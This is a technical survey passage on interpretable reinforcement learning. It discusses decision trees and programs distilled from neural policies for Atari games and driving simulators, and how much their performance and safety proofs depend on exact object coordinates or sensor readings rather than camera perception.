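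These lists can be much longer than a game requires. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) roughly estimates how many quantities matter for playing well, and the table below shows its figures for three of the four games. The gap between the list's length and the estimate is largest in Breakout, presumably because OCAtari lists every brick as a separate object.

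| Game | Inputs from OCAtari | Estimated relevant quantities | Actions | Score that counts as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20 | about 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Seaquest | 180 | no estimate | 18 | 2,000 |
| Space Invaders | 188 | more than 40 | 6 | 680 |
| Breakout | 452 | 15 to 25 | 4 | 30 |

Kohler and colleagues generally counted a game as solved when a student's score reached the DQN's or a human's, whichever was lower. Some students solved Pong, and a tree offered the best balance between score and simplicity. No student solved Seaquest. Across the four games, trees tended to do better than linear rules and small networks.

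The study also examined what makes a policy hard to follow. Kohler and colleagues translated every student into plain Python, then measured how long it took to choose an action and how many bytes the program occupied. They used these measurements as stand-ins for how hard it would be for a person to work through the policy or read all of it. They then fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict both measurements from the properties of each task. The number of inputs was the strongest predictor of both, with 81% of the total importance for time per action and 36% for program size.

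This finding concerns the resources required and doesn't directly explain why some games remain unsolved. It also rests on 16 tasks, of which 13 have at most 24 inputs and the other three, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Breakout, have at least 180. The effect of the number of inputs would therefore be hard to separate from the effect of anything else that sets those three games apart.

OCAtari, INTERPRETER and this study also share authors, so much of the evidence on Atari trees comes from overlapping teams using the same object lists. Replication by other groups would be valuable, particularly for the games with many objects.

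### What newer work uses as input

Recent papers on readable policies still don't use raw frames. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026), a large language model writes and revises Python programs that play eight Atari games, including Pong, Breakout and Seaquest. Each program receives OCAtari's object list. In Pong, the starting program returns the ball's current position and moves at random, while the learned one uses geometry to decide where the paddle should go.

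In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start from distilled trees with up to 1,024 leaves and remove branches while checking that the return doesn't fall too far. They tested classic control tasks and simulated robots, where the simulator supplies exact positions and speeds, but no Atari games.

The Breakout system Kolonin describes also plays from object coordinates, though it isn't a tree. Kolonin acknowledges that the hand-written vision code that produces the coordinates is specific to the game and may give the system an unfair advantage over methods that learn from pixels.

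Good coordinates didn't make learning reliable either. When the system learned from scratch, its average score over 1,000 games ranged from 3 to 30 across 30 random seeds. It also failed to reach high scores from scratch when it used only one past state, which doesn't show the ball's direction.

Kolonin's earlier ping-pong experiments compared raw and symbolic inputs with the same learner, but the evidence for distilled Atari trees is less direct. The trees in INTERPRETER and in the work of Bastani and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues received only symbolic inputs. None of these studies trained the same kind of tree on frames and compared the returns, so we can't tell from their results how much of a tree's success is due to the coordinates.

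### Why coordinates aren't always enough

Tennis is the most informative failure, because it has only 16 inputs and the teacher played better than the tree from the same object coordinates. Those coordinates therefore contained enough information for better play, so the tree's weaker play must come from its size or from the way INTERPRETER fits it.

A further experiment suggests that the fitting is at least part of the cause. The researchers noticed that the teacher's strategy has two parts, one for playing above the net and one for playing below it. They extracted a separate 32-node tree for each part and chose between the trees by checking whether the player was above or below the opponent. The combination outscored single trees of 32 and 64 nodes.

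The two trees and the test that joins them form a single oblique tree with 65 nodes. The test compares the difference between two coordinates with a threshold, so INTERPRETER could have placed it at the root. A better tree of almost the same size therefore existed, but CART's greedy search didn't find it, and a person had to look at the game and supply the first split. The researchers claim only that the combination improved on the single trees, not that it matched the teacher.

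The failure in Seaquest is harder to explain. The game has 18 possible actions, many objects and a long list of inputs, and Kohler and colleagues tried only a few students of each type, with trees of at most 128 nodes. Their teacher may also have reacted to things in the frames that the object list omits. The INTERPRETER paper gives Seaquest's oxygen bar as an example of information that a tree can't use if the symbolic state leaves it out. Any of these factors could alone have kept the students below 2,000 points, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

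Trees also score lower than their teachers on simulated robots, where the inputs are exact and there are no images to interpret. Ringer and Tokic's distilled trees averaged 5,023 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, compared with 8,898 for the teacher. On the walking robot Walker2d, they averaged 1,815, compared with the teacher's 3,917. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves probably explains the gap.

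A result from Bastani and colleagues fits this explanation. Their tree for the same kind of runner had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, close to its teacher's 4,189. The teachers were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a tree can need thousands of nodes even with ideal inputs. A tree that large isn't easy to read, and it gives a verifier many more cases to check.

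A person usually chooses the quantities, and that choice also matters because the list can leave out something essential. For example, OCAtari can't provide the maze in Ms. Pac-Man because the console's memory doesn't encode the walls, so a tree without that information has to learn the layout from experience.

A list of object coordinates can also include a misleading one. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.9% correlated, and one test in an INTERPRETER program used the opponent's height where the ball's would have made more sense. The program played well until the opponent behaved differently. Its performance dropped in a variant where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which came from SCoBots, an earlier project on readable game-playing rules. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's in that test prevented the drop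 and didn't hurt performance in the normal game. VIPER's tree couldn't have used the opponent's height, because Bastani and colleagues had left the opponent off the list.

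## Driving simulators: programs that read sensors instead of a camera

Mistakes matter more in driving than in Atari games, which strengthens the case for a controller that a computer can verify. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), an early attempt, distills a neural teacher into a short program that drives a race car in TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator. Like the Atari trees that play from object coordinates, the program takes ready-made quantities as input, in this case sensor readings.

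### The inputs

TORCS provides up to 89 sensor readings and can also provide the 3D picture from a chosen camera. Verma and colleagues used 29 of the readings and left out the picture. They ran the simulator in practice mode, which removes decisions such as when to stop for fuel, and their policies controlled only acceleration and steering.

They don't list all 29 readings, but *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013), the manual for a TORCS competition, defines several of the usual ones:

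- the track position, which is the car's distance from the centre line, on a scale where 0 is the centre and −1 and +1 are the edges;
- the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the track;
- the engine speed in rotations per minute (RPM);
- 19 range finders, each of which gives the distance to the track edge in one direction, up to 200 metres.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018) trains a neural driver in TORCS and also gives it the car's speed along, across and perpendicular to the road surface. The range finders have no noise unless the user turns it on.

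### The template and the search

The space of all possible programs is too large to search, so Verma and colleagues restricted it with a template, which they call a sketch. Every program that fits the template switches between PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, a standard engineering tool for keeping a reading close to a target. If $h_t$ is the reading at time $t$ and $\epsilon$ is the target, the controller outputs

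$$a_t = c_1(\epsilon - h_t) + c_2\sum_{i=0}^{4}(\epsilon - h_{t-i}) + c_3(h_{t-1} - h_t).$$

The first term responds to the current error, the second to the errors over the last five readings, and the third to how fast the reading is changing. The template leaves open the sensor, the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, and the conditions for switching between controllers. Those conditions may compare a weighted sum of readings with a threshold, so the program resembles a small oblique tree with a formula at each leaf instead of a fixed action.

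The search algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), fills in the template as follows:

1. Train a neural teacher by reinforcement learning, let it drive a lap, and record its sensor readings and actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate these actions closely, try them on the track, and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Collect more examples as in DAgger, with the current program driving a lap.
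4. Look for a program with a similar structure whose outputs are closer to the teacher's over all the examples so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Without step 3, the search found no program within the 12-hour limit that could finish the race. It also failed on both training tracks without the template. Without a teacher, it found only a slow program on the easier track and none on the harder one.

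### A learned program

The program that NDPS found for acceleration on the harder track, Aalborg, uses only two of the 29 readings. In simpler notation, and with engine speed rescaled to small numbers, it looks like this:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 * (target - RPM)
             + 0.01 * (sum of the last five values of target - RPM)
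             + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
```

One program sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. The steering program is a single PID controller that keeps the track position near zero. Neither program uses the range finders, so neither can detect a bend ahead.

The thresholds require extremely accurate inputs. On a track 10 metres wide, a track position of 0.001 is 5 millimetres from the centre line. A camera system would often choose the wrong branch with a threshold this fine, but this probably wouldn't matter much. When Verma and colleagues ran the search without allowing branches, the resulting program was only 0.04 seconds slower per lap on the easier track and about 6 seconds slower on Aalborg.

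Steering is more sensitive. Its third term multiplies the latest change in track position by 49.98. If one reading is wrong by 0.01, which is 5 centimetres on the same 10-metre-wide track, this term shifts the steering output by 0.5, then by 0.5 in the opposite direction at the next step. The standard deviation of the program's steering over a whole race at Aalborg was 0.25. These shifts are calculated from the published coefficients, and Verma and colleagues didn't test them. Their program works with exact readings, but a camera's estimates would need smoothing first. A proof for camera-based lane keeping would also have to assume a limit on such errors, known as a perception contract.

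### Lap times and unfamiliar tracks

The programs were slower than their teachers, particularly on Aalborg, where the difference was 45%. The teachers crashed on all four tracks they hadn't trained on, whereas the programs finished every one.

| Track | Use | Neural teacher | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | training | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 |
| CG Track 2 | unfamiliar | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
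| E-Road | unfamiliar | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Aalborg | training | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| Alpine 2 | unfamiliar | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Ruudskogen | unfamiliar | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

It would be natural to conclude that programs generalise better than neural networks. However, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs coped with unfamiliar tracks because they drove more slowly. They tested this by training neural networks with the reward

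$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is its angle to the track and $d$ is its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used $\beta = 1$. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ halves the reward for moving forward but leaves the penalties unchanged, so the network learns to drive more cautiously.

Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it. Of those 13, 76% also finished one unfamiliar track and 69% finished the other. Only 4 of the 15 networks trained on Aalborg learned to complete it, but all four also finished both unfamiliar tracks they were tested on. They averaged 2:24 on Aalborg, about 14 seconds faster than the program.

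These results undermine the claim that a neural network can't transfer to new tracks, although the low success rates in training show that cautious networks were hard to obtain. The programs still have the separate advantage of being easier to read and verify.

### Blocked sensors

Verma and colleagues came closest to testing perception when they blocked sensors. They chose the track position and engine speed sensors because the programs depend on these two. During the race, each sensor had a fixed probability of giving no reading, and otherwise gave the correct one.

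| Track | Probability of blocking | Teacher's distance before crashing | Program's distance before crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

The programs got much further than the teachers, which is surprising because the test targeted the programs' only inputs. But they still crashed, and at Aalborg the program covered just over half a lap with 50% blocking.

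Perception modules often give a wrong reading instead of none. When a blocked sensor gives no reading, a controller could in principle detect the fault and slow down. But when a neural network misreads a shadow as a lane marking, it still outputs a track position, and the controller can't tell from that number alone that it is wrong. Such errors can also persist for many frames, for example while the car drives along the shadow. Verma and colleagues describe their programs as tolerating more noise than the teachers, but this experiment removed readings rather than replacing them with wrong ones.

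### The properties they proved

Verma and colleagues used symbolic verification tools to prove limits on how abruptly the acceleration program can react and on how large the steering and acceleration outputs can get. If the last six changes in the engine-speed reading add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. For all inputs within a reasonable range, the steering output stays below 101.08 in magnitude and the acceleration output stays between −54.53 and 53.03. The researchers acknowledge that the limits on output size are of little use in TORCS, because the simulator clips the outputs to much narrower ranges.

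Neither property guarantees that the car stays on the track, because the proofs cover only the program. Proving that would require closed-loop verification. The proofs also don't show that the sensor readings are correct. If the engine-speed sensor is stuck at one value, both the reading and the acceleration are perfectly smooth, however badly the car is driving.

The proofs would still have been difficult to carry out on the teacher network. It has three layers of 600 nodes each, plus some smaller ones, and a leading neural network verifier at the time had only been tested on networks up to 300 nodes wide. Verma and colleagues describe extending their method to perceptual inputs as a natural next step.

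### PROPEL: improving the program and the teacher together

A distilled program can be much worse than its teacher if the teacher's behaviour doesn't fit the template. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, address this with an algorithm called PROPEL, which never lets the teacher move far from the program. Each round starts with a program $\pi$ and trains a neural network $f$ to add a small correction to its output:

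$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The combination $h$ then serves as the teacher, and PROPEL distils it into a new program with DAgger. The next round starts from that program. The method can also produce regression trees, which are decision trees with numbers at their leaves.

The experiments again used 29 TORCS sensor readings and no camera images. The table below shows the median lap time in seconds over 25 training runs, followed by the share of runs that ended in a crash. "No lap" means the policy crashed in more than half the runs.

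| Track | Neural network | NDPS program | VIPER tree | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 (24%) | 108.3 (24%) | 83.6 (24%) | 93.7 (4%) | 78.3 (4%) |
| E-Road | 89.7 (28%) | 126.8 (28%) | 87.5 (28%) | 119.2 (4%) | 79.4 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 (40%) | 163.3 (40%) | 110.6 (40%) | 147.3 (12%) | 109.8 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | no lap (68%) | no lap (68%) | no lap (68%) | 124.6 (16%) | 118.8 (24%) |
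| Alpine 2 | no lap (92%) | no lap (92%) | no lap (92%) | 256.6 (16%) | 236.0 (36%) |

NDPS and VIPER crashed exactly as often as the neural network, presumably because they copied it and so couldn't learn a skill it lacked. PROPEL crashed much less often. Its trees were faster than its programs on every track, and faster than the neural network on G-Track and E-Road.

Much of PROPEL's reliability seems to come from starting with a simple hand-written PID controller, which never crashed but took about 313 seconds per lap on G-Track. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from the neural network instead, the programs and trees crashed in 68% of runs on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine 2, as the network did.

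PROPEL's policies only sometimes transferred to new tracks. With five tracks, there are 20 ways to train on one and test on another. The programs completed a lap in at least half the runs for 10 of these pairs, the trees for 5 and the neural network for 2. Programs trained on G-Track, for example, usually crashed on Aalborg, Ruudskogen and Alpine 2.

The verification again concerned smoothness. An SMT solver took 0.49 seconds to prove a limit on how quickly one program's acceleration can change, but Verma and colleagues didn't prove that any of the policies avoids a crash.

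### Trees and programs for roads and parking spaces

*Can you trust your autonomous car?* (2021) comes closer to a safety proof for road driving. It trains a neural policy to keep a safe distance from other vehicles, then extracts a decision tree designed to preserve that behaviour. It reports that the tree is safer than the neural policy, and proves that the policies avoid all catastrophic events under linearised dynamics, which replace a vehicle's nonlinear equations of motion with linear approximations. This makes the proof easier but limits it to situations where the approximation is accurate. The linearised equations also relate distances and speeds rather than camera images.

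Fraunhofer's *AI framework for autonomous systems* describes a similar method for overtaking several vehicles on a highway, SafeVIPER, which trains a neural policy to keep a safe distance and then extracts a decision tree from the policy.

A tree can also explain a safety mechanism instead of driving the car. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a highway simulator in which the agent can change lanes, accelerate, brake or do nothing. A shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions, keeps the car at least 20 metres from other vehicles. In the version with two lanes and variable speed, the shield has size 3,553, while the trees that explain it have size 113 or less. One rule in these trees forbids a lane change when another car is alongside in the next lane. The rule is easy to read, but it only helps if something has already detected the other car and assigned it to the correct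 lane.

Other researchers train trees for driving without distillation. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduces trees with simple linear controllers that standard gradient methods can train by reinforcement learning. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) argues that such trees are quick to verify, which makes safety guarantees possible.

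Parking is a smaller problem, but it has proved difficult even with exact distances. Rajabpour and colleagues retested an earlier method that learns a program for leaving a parking space between two cars. The program receives the distances to the cars in front and behind, along with the controlled car's horizontal position and angle. It drives the car forward while turning left until it gets too close to the car in front, then reverses while turning right, and repeats this until the car is clear.

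The programs and neural networks were trained on wider gaps between the parked cars and tested on narrower ones. The programs succeeded from 26% of starting positions in training and 16% in the test, while the networks' success rate fell from 86% to 18%. Only two of the 30 programs, and none of the 15 networks, succeeded from all 100 test positions.

### Quantities a real vehicle has to estimate

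A simulator stores the position and speed of every object because it needs them to run the scene, so it can pass them to a controller with almost no extra work. A real car can measure some of the same quantities directly, such as engine speed. The NDPS programs use engine speed and track position, and track position is much harder for a real car to obtain.

A real car has to locate the lane to calculate its track position, but lane markings can be worn, covered by snow or absent at a junction, and roadworks may leave two conflicting sets. The TORCS range finders have a similar advantage over real hardware because they give the distance to the track edge, whereas a laser scanner gives the distance to whatever surface reflects its beam. If the edge is only a painted line, the laser may measure the distance to a fence well beyond it.

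Driving among other cars also requires estimating their speed. Suppose a camera system estimates the distance to the car ahead ten times per second, with an error of up to half a metre. Subtracting one estimate from the next can give a relative speed that is wrong by 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour. Averaging over a longer period reduces the error but delays the response when the car ahead brakes.

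The most serious difficulty is knowing which objects exist. A simulator's list contains every car, but a detector can miss one or report one that isn't there. If a tree tests the distance to the car ahead and the detector misses that car, the input will probably be the value for "no car", such as a very large distance. The tree may then accelerate, which is the correct action for that input. A 20-metre safety rule fails in the same way, because it can't account for a vehicle the detector missed.

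Researchers could measure the effect of these errors directly by keeping a program unchanged, replacing the simulator's readings with estimates from camera images of the same moments, and comparing lap times and crashes. TORCS can supply both readings and images, but the racing experiments described here used only the readings, so they don't show how much performance the programs would lose with a camera.

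Researchers have built the kind of component such a test would need. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) cites 2015 work by Chen and colleagues in which a convolutional neural network estimates quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, and a hand-programmed controller can use those estimates to drive on a highway.

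## Putting a neural network in front of the tree

The usual remedy is to split the policy into two parts. A perception module, usually a neural network, turns the image into a short list of numbers. A symbolic controller, such as a tree or a program, then uses those numbers to choose an action. The controller has few inputs, so it can stay small enough for a verifier to analyse.

However, researchers who use this design distill and verify only the controller, so its actions, and any proof about it, still depend on a neural network that nobody has distilled or verified. This dependence is the perception bottleneck. How serious it is depends partly on what the numbers the network outputs mean. Some researchers let the network form them freely during training, while others require each number to describe a particular object.

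### Sixteen features without names

In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a convolutional network compresses each stack of four frames into 16 features, F1 to F16, which the tree takes as input. Qian and colleagues trained neural teachers on the games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, let each teacher play 1,000 episodes, and stored the features of every state with the teacher's action. They then fitted a tree to these pairs by behaviour cloning, without DAgger's extra rounds. For comparison, they also fitted logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum, and linear regression, which predicts the action's number directly.

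The table shows how much of the teacher's return each copy kept.

| Game | Teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |

Qian and colleagues also trained teachers with A2C (advantage actor-critic), another reinforcement learning algorithm. In both games, the A2C teacher took the same action in every recorded state. Any model can copy a constant choice, so the A2C results are uninformative.

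The other teachers may also have been fairly easy to copy. The statistics for one leaf of the Ms. Pac-Man tree suggest that the PPO teacher used only four of the nine available actions. The games ran in a version that doesn't repeat actions at random, so episodes may have been very similar. If so, the tree would rarely have been given a state unlike those in its training data.

Even so, these trees did much better than one would expect from trees over raw pixels, probably because the convolutional network had already turned the pixels into useful features. The last layer of a neural policy typically chooses an action by comparing weighted sums of the features it receives, so training pushes the earlier layers to produce features from which a simple rule can pick the right action. If the other layers have their standard sizes, this network has about 128,000 weights, all of which remain outside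 the tree.

Results from a third game, LunarLander, give some support to this explanation. The player lands a spacecraft, and the tree received eight physical quantities, such as height, speed and angle, instead of learned features. It kept 81.8% of the PPO teacher's return, 55.0% of the A2C teacher's and 45.6% of the DQN teacher's. The games are too different for a fair comparison, but these results show that exact, named inputs don't automatically make a tree do better.

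### Why a safety property can't refer to F13

In one Ms. Pac-Man state, the tree copied from the PPO teacher reaches its decision like this:

```
F13 = 6.81     F13 <= 0.81?     no
F7  = 0.00     F7  <= 1.97?     yes
F11 = 11.71    F11 <= 20.08?    yes
choose action 7
```

This leaf receives 76,141 of the recorded states, and the teacher chose action 7 in 99.7% of them. Qian and colleagues had a language model explain the path in plain English, and the explanation was that F13 exceeded its threshold while F7 and F11 fell below theirs. The model had no other information, because nobody knows whether F13 relates to a ghost, a pellet or a wall. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning.

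This makes it very hard to state a safety property. Suppose we want to prove that Ms. Pac-Man never moves towards a ghost less than 10 pixels away. The unsafe set would have to be a set of values for F1 to F16, and the only connection between those values and the ghost's distance is the convolutional network. We would again face the problem of defining an unsafe image, and would also have to work out which feature values the network produces for those images.

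A suitable set of values may not even exist. If the teacher acts the same way in a dangerous situation and a harmless one, the network may give images of both nearly the same 16 features. No inequality over the features could then separate them.

A solver could still prove facts about the tree, such as that it always chooses action 7 when F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. But we wouldn't learn anything about ghosts from this. The proof might also stop being relevant once someone retrained the network, because F13 could then respond to different things. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, an earlier paper by two of the three ReShap researchers, also used 16 features and a PPO teacher for Ms. Pac-Man. Its tree first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283.

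This discrepancy also affects ReShap's evidence about readability. In a study, 50 participants had to work out by hand which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose. The published questions use values such as 15,111.683 for feature 12, which fit the earlier tree but not the one shown above. The study therefore seems to provide little evidence about the new trees. People can also follow a path through a tree without understanding why the policy takes an action.

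*ReShap* also displays trees cut to a depth of three but reports the returns of the full trees. A tree of that depth has at most eight leaves, so it couldn't output all 18 actions in RoadRunner. The 98.9% and 102.7% therefore apply to the full trees, which may be far too large to read.

### Objects with names

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, require every input to have a meaning. Their agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), work in three stages:

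1. An object extractor turns recent frames into a list of objects, each with a category, a current and a previous position, a size, a colour and, where available, an orientation.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations from this list, such as an object's speed or the horizontal distance between two objects.
3. A tree picks an action from the relations and object properties.

Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, to play from the relations and properties. They then distill it into the tree with VIPER. This teacher network therefore uses the same named quantities as the tree, not pixels.

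In one state of the game Skiing, the tree turns right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels from the player horizontally. This condition refers to something on the screen, unlike a test on F13, so a person can judge whether it makes sense and use the same distance in a safety property.

The second stage is important for the tree because an axis-aligned tree, unlike a neural network, can't learn to subtract one coordinate from another. Without the relations, the trees got worse in six of nine games, whereas the small neural networks got noticeably worse in only one.

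Because the inputs have names, people can also intervene. In the "guided" version, Delfosse and colleagues removed objects, properties and relations they considered unimportant, and in some games they added rewards based on the remaining ones. The table shows the average scores. "Pixel policy" means a convolutional network trained with PPO on the same number of frames. The paper describes the SCoBots as tree policies.

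| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Pixel policy | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
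| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The unguided SCoBots scored higher than the pixel policies in seven of the nine games, although some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Guidance helped most in Skiing, which doesn't reward the player for passing between flags until the end of a run. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the distance to the flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. They fixed this by also rewarding speed. The pixel policies didn't get these extra rewards, so the guided scores don't allow a fair comparison between trees and pixels.

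The pixel policies also weren't especially strong. In an older version of the games, which doesn't repeat actions at random, the same kind of policy averaged 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. That version is easier, so those scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that matching the pixel policies in the newer version is a fairly modest achievement.

The main limitation is that Delfosse and colleagues took the object lists from OCAtari instead of extracting them from the images, so the perception stage was nearly perfect.

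They did run one test with imperfect perception. They gave each object a 5% chance of going undetected and added random noise to its position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. The agents learned policies comparable to those trained on clean lists in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents were the small neural networks, not the trees, and they trained with the noise from the start, so the test doesn't show how a tree distilled from clean data would cope with a noisy detector.

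Noise of this size could cause more trouble for a tree than for a network because a tree's thresholds are abrupt. If an object is 3 pixels from a threshold, the noise puts it on the wrong side in about one frame in six. A speed calculated from two successive positions has a larger standard error, about 4.2 pixels per step if the position errors are independent.

### How to get an object list from an image

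Outside an emulator, information about the objects can't be read from memory, so someone has to build an extractor. One option is a supervised detector, a neural network trained on images in which people or software have marked the objects. It needs a fixed set of categories and many labelled examples. OCAtari can label Atari images automatically, but people usually have to draw or check the labels for road scenes.

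Unsupervised object discovery doesn't need labels. Methods such as SPACE and slot attention train a network to break an image into parts from which it can rebuild the original. The parts are unnamed, so a person still has to work out which one is the ball. These methods can also miss tiny objects, because leaving out a ball of a few pixels barely affects how well the rebuilt image matches the original. Delfosse and colleagues mention supervised and unsupervised extractors as possible replacements for OCAtari. They cite earlier work in which unsupervised extractors could replace it during play, but with lower performance. They report no detection accuracy for either type.

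#### Training perception and policy together

Both kinds of extractor usually stay fixed while the policy learns. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, instead use the game's rewards to improve the extractor. Their method, INSIGHT, works as follows:

1. Neural agents that can already play the game record about 10,000 frames.
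2. Two large vision models label the frames. FastSAM divides every tenth frame into regions, and DeAOT tracks the regions from frame to frame.
3. A small convolutional network learns from these labels to predict which objects are present, where they are and how big they are.
4. The small network then continues to train together with two policies. A neural policy plays the game using the network's internal features, and a symbolic policy learns to imitate it using only the predicted coordinates.

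The symbolic policy is a set of short equations instead of a tree. In the last step, training minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ppo}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ng}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_{\text{cnn}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cnn}}.$$

The first term rewards good play by the neural policy, the second penalises the symbolic policy for differing from it, the third keeps the equations short, and the fourth penalises errors in the predicted objects.

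Luo and colleagues compared this with a version that froze the perception network before policy training. The table shows the average coordinate error as a percentage of the coordinate range. "Relevant objects" are those the symbolic policy uses.

| Game | Relevant objects, frozen | Relevant objects, joint | All objects, frozen | All objects, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
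| BeamRider | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Enduro | 12.2 | 6.7 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| Space Invaders | 11.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Freeway | 18.7 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 16.3 |

Joint training reduced the error for relevant objects in all five games, but it reduced the average error over all objects only in Pong. This makes sense if the aim is a high score, but it's less reassuring for safety, because the safety property may be about an object that rarely affects the reward, such as a pedestrian on an almost empty road.

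The errors also vary a lot between games. In Pong, the error is 1.3% of the screen's height, which is less than 3 pixels, and the paddle is 16 pixels tall. In Freeway, it is 14.8%, or about 31 pixels. The reference positions appear to be the labels from FastSAM and DeAOT, so the table wouldn't show mistakes that the small network copied from them.

Despite these errors, INSIGHT's policy scored 32.7 in Freeway, compared with 29.6 for a human tester. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the coordinates are right. Joint training could even make the coordinates less accurate, because it pushes them towards whatever values help the policy imitate its teacher. The fourth term is meant to keep them close to the labelled positions.

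But joint training clearly improved play. The version with frozen perception did worse than the full method in all five games. The full method matched or beat a neural policy of the same design in all nine games tested. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, it succeeded in 63% of attempts, compared with 49% for the neural policy.

Luo and colleagues also trained a neural policy that could use only the predicted coordinates. It scored lower than the ordinary neural policy in six of the nine games. In BeamRider, for example, it scored 1,614 and the ordinary policy scored 3,868. INSIGHT's equations also use only coordinates, but they reached 3,828 in that game by imitating a policy with richer inputs. This supports the case for distillation, since coordinates can be enough to play well even when they are a poor basis for learning by trial and error.

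#### Evolved vision modules

In *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, Custode and Iacca (2022) evolve an interpretable vision module together with the module that chooses the action, without a neural teacher. Without stochastic frame-skipping, in which the game repeats each action for a random number of frames, their Atari results were comparable to those of black-box methods. Performance fell when they turned frame-skipping on. One possible reason is that, without this randomness, a policy can succeed by repeating a fixed sequence of moves, which doesn't require good perception.

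#### Vision-language models

A person normally decides which objects and properties the list should contain. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) hands this job to models that process both images and text. The method is called iTRACE:

1. GPT-4o receives a short description of the environment and some example images, and proposes a list of useful features. For Skiing, these include the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree.
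2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code that calculates the features from image regions found by Segment Anything, a general segmentation model.
3. The code labels images collected from the environment. A small convolutional network trains on 7,000 of them and then replaces the code.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a tree on the network's outputs, without distillation. The tree has axis-aligned tests and a simple linear formula for each action at its leaves.

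The researchers requested the feature list 50 times and the code 50 times, and used the most common result of each to reduce the effect of random mistakes. The small network is needed because running the segmentation and the code takes about 20,000 times as long as running the network.

The researchers tested iTRACE on Skiing, a highway simulator and BabyAI, a grid world where the agent has to reach a red ball. The trees performed close to a convolutional network trained on the images, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on the same features. On most yes-or-no features, such as whether a wall is in front of the agent, the small network's output matched the code's more than 95% of the time. But this measures only how well the network copies the code. If the code labels a decoration as the skier and the network does the same, the comparison counts that as a success.

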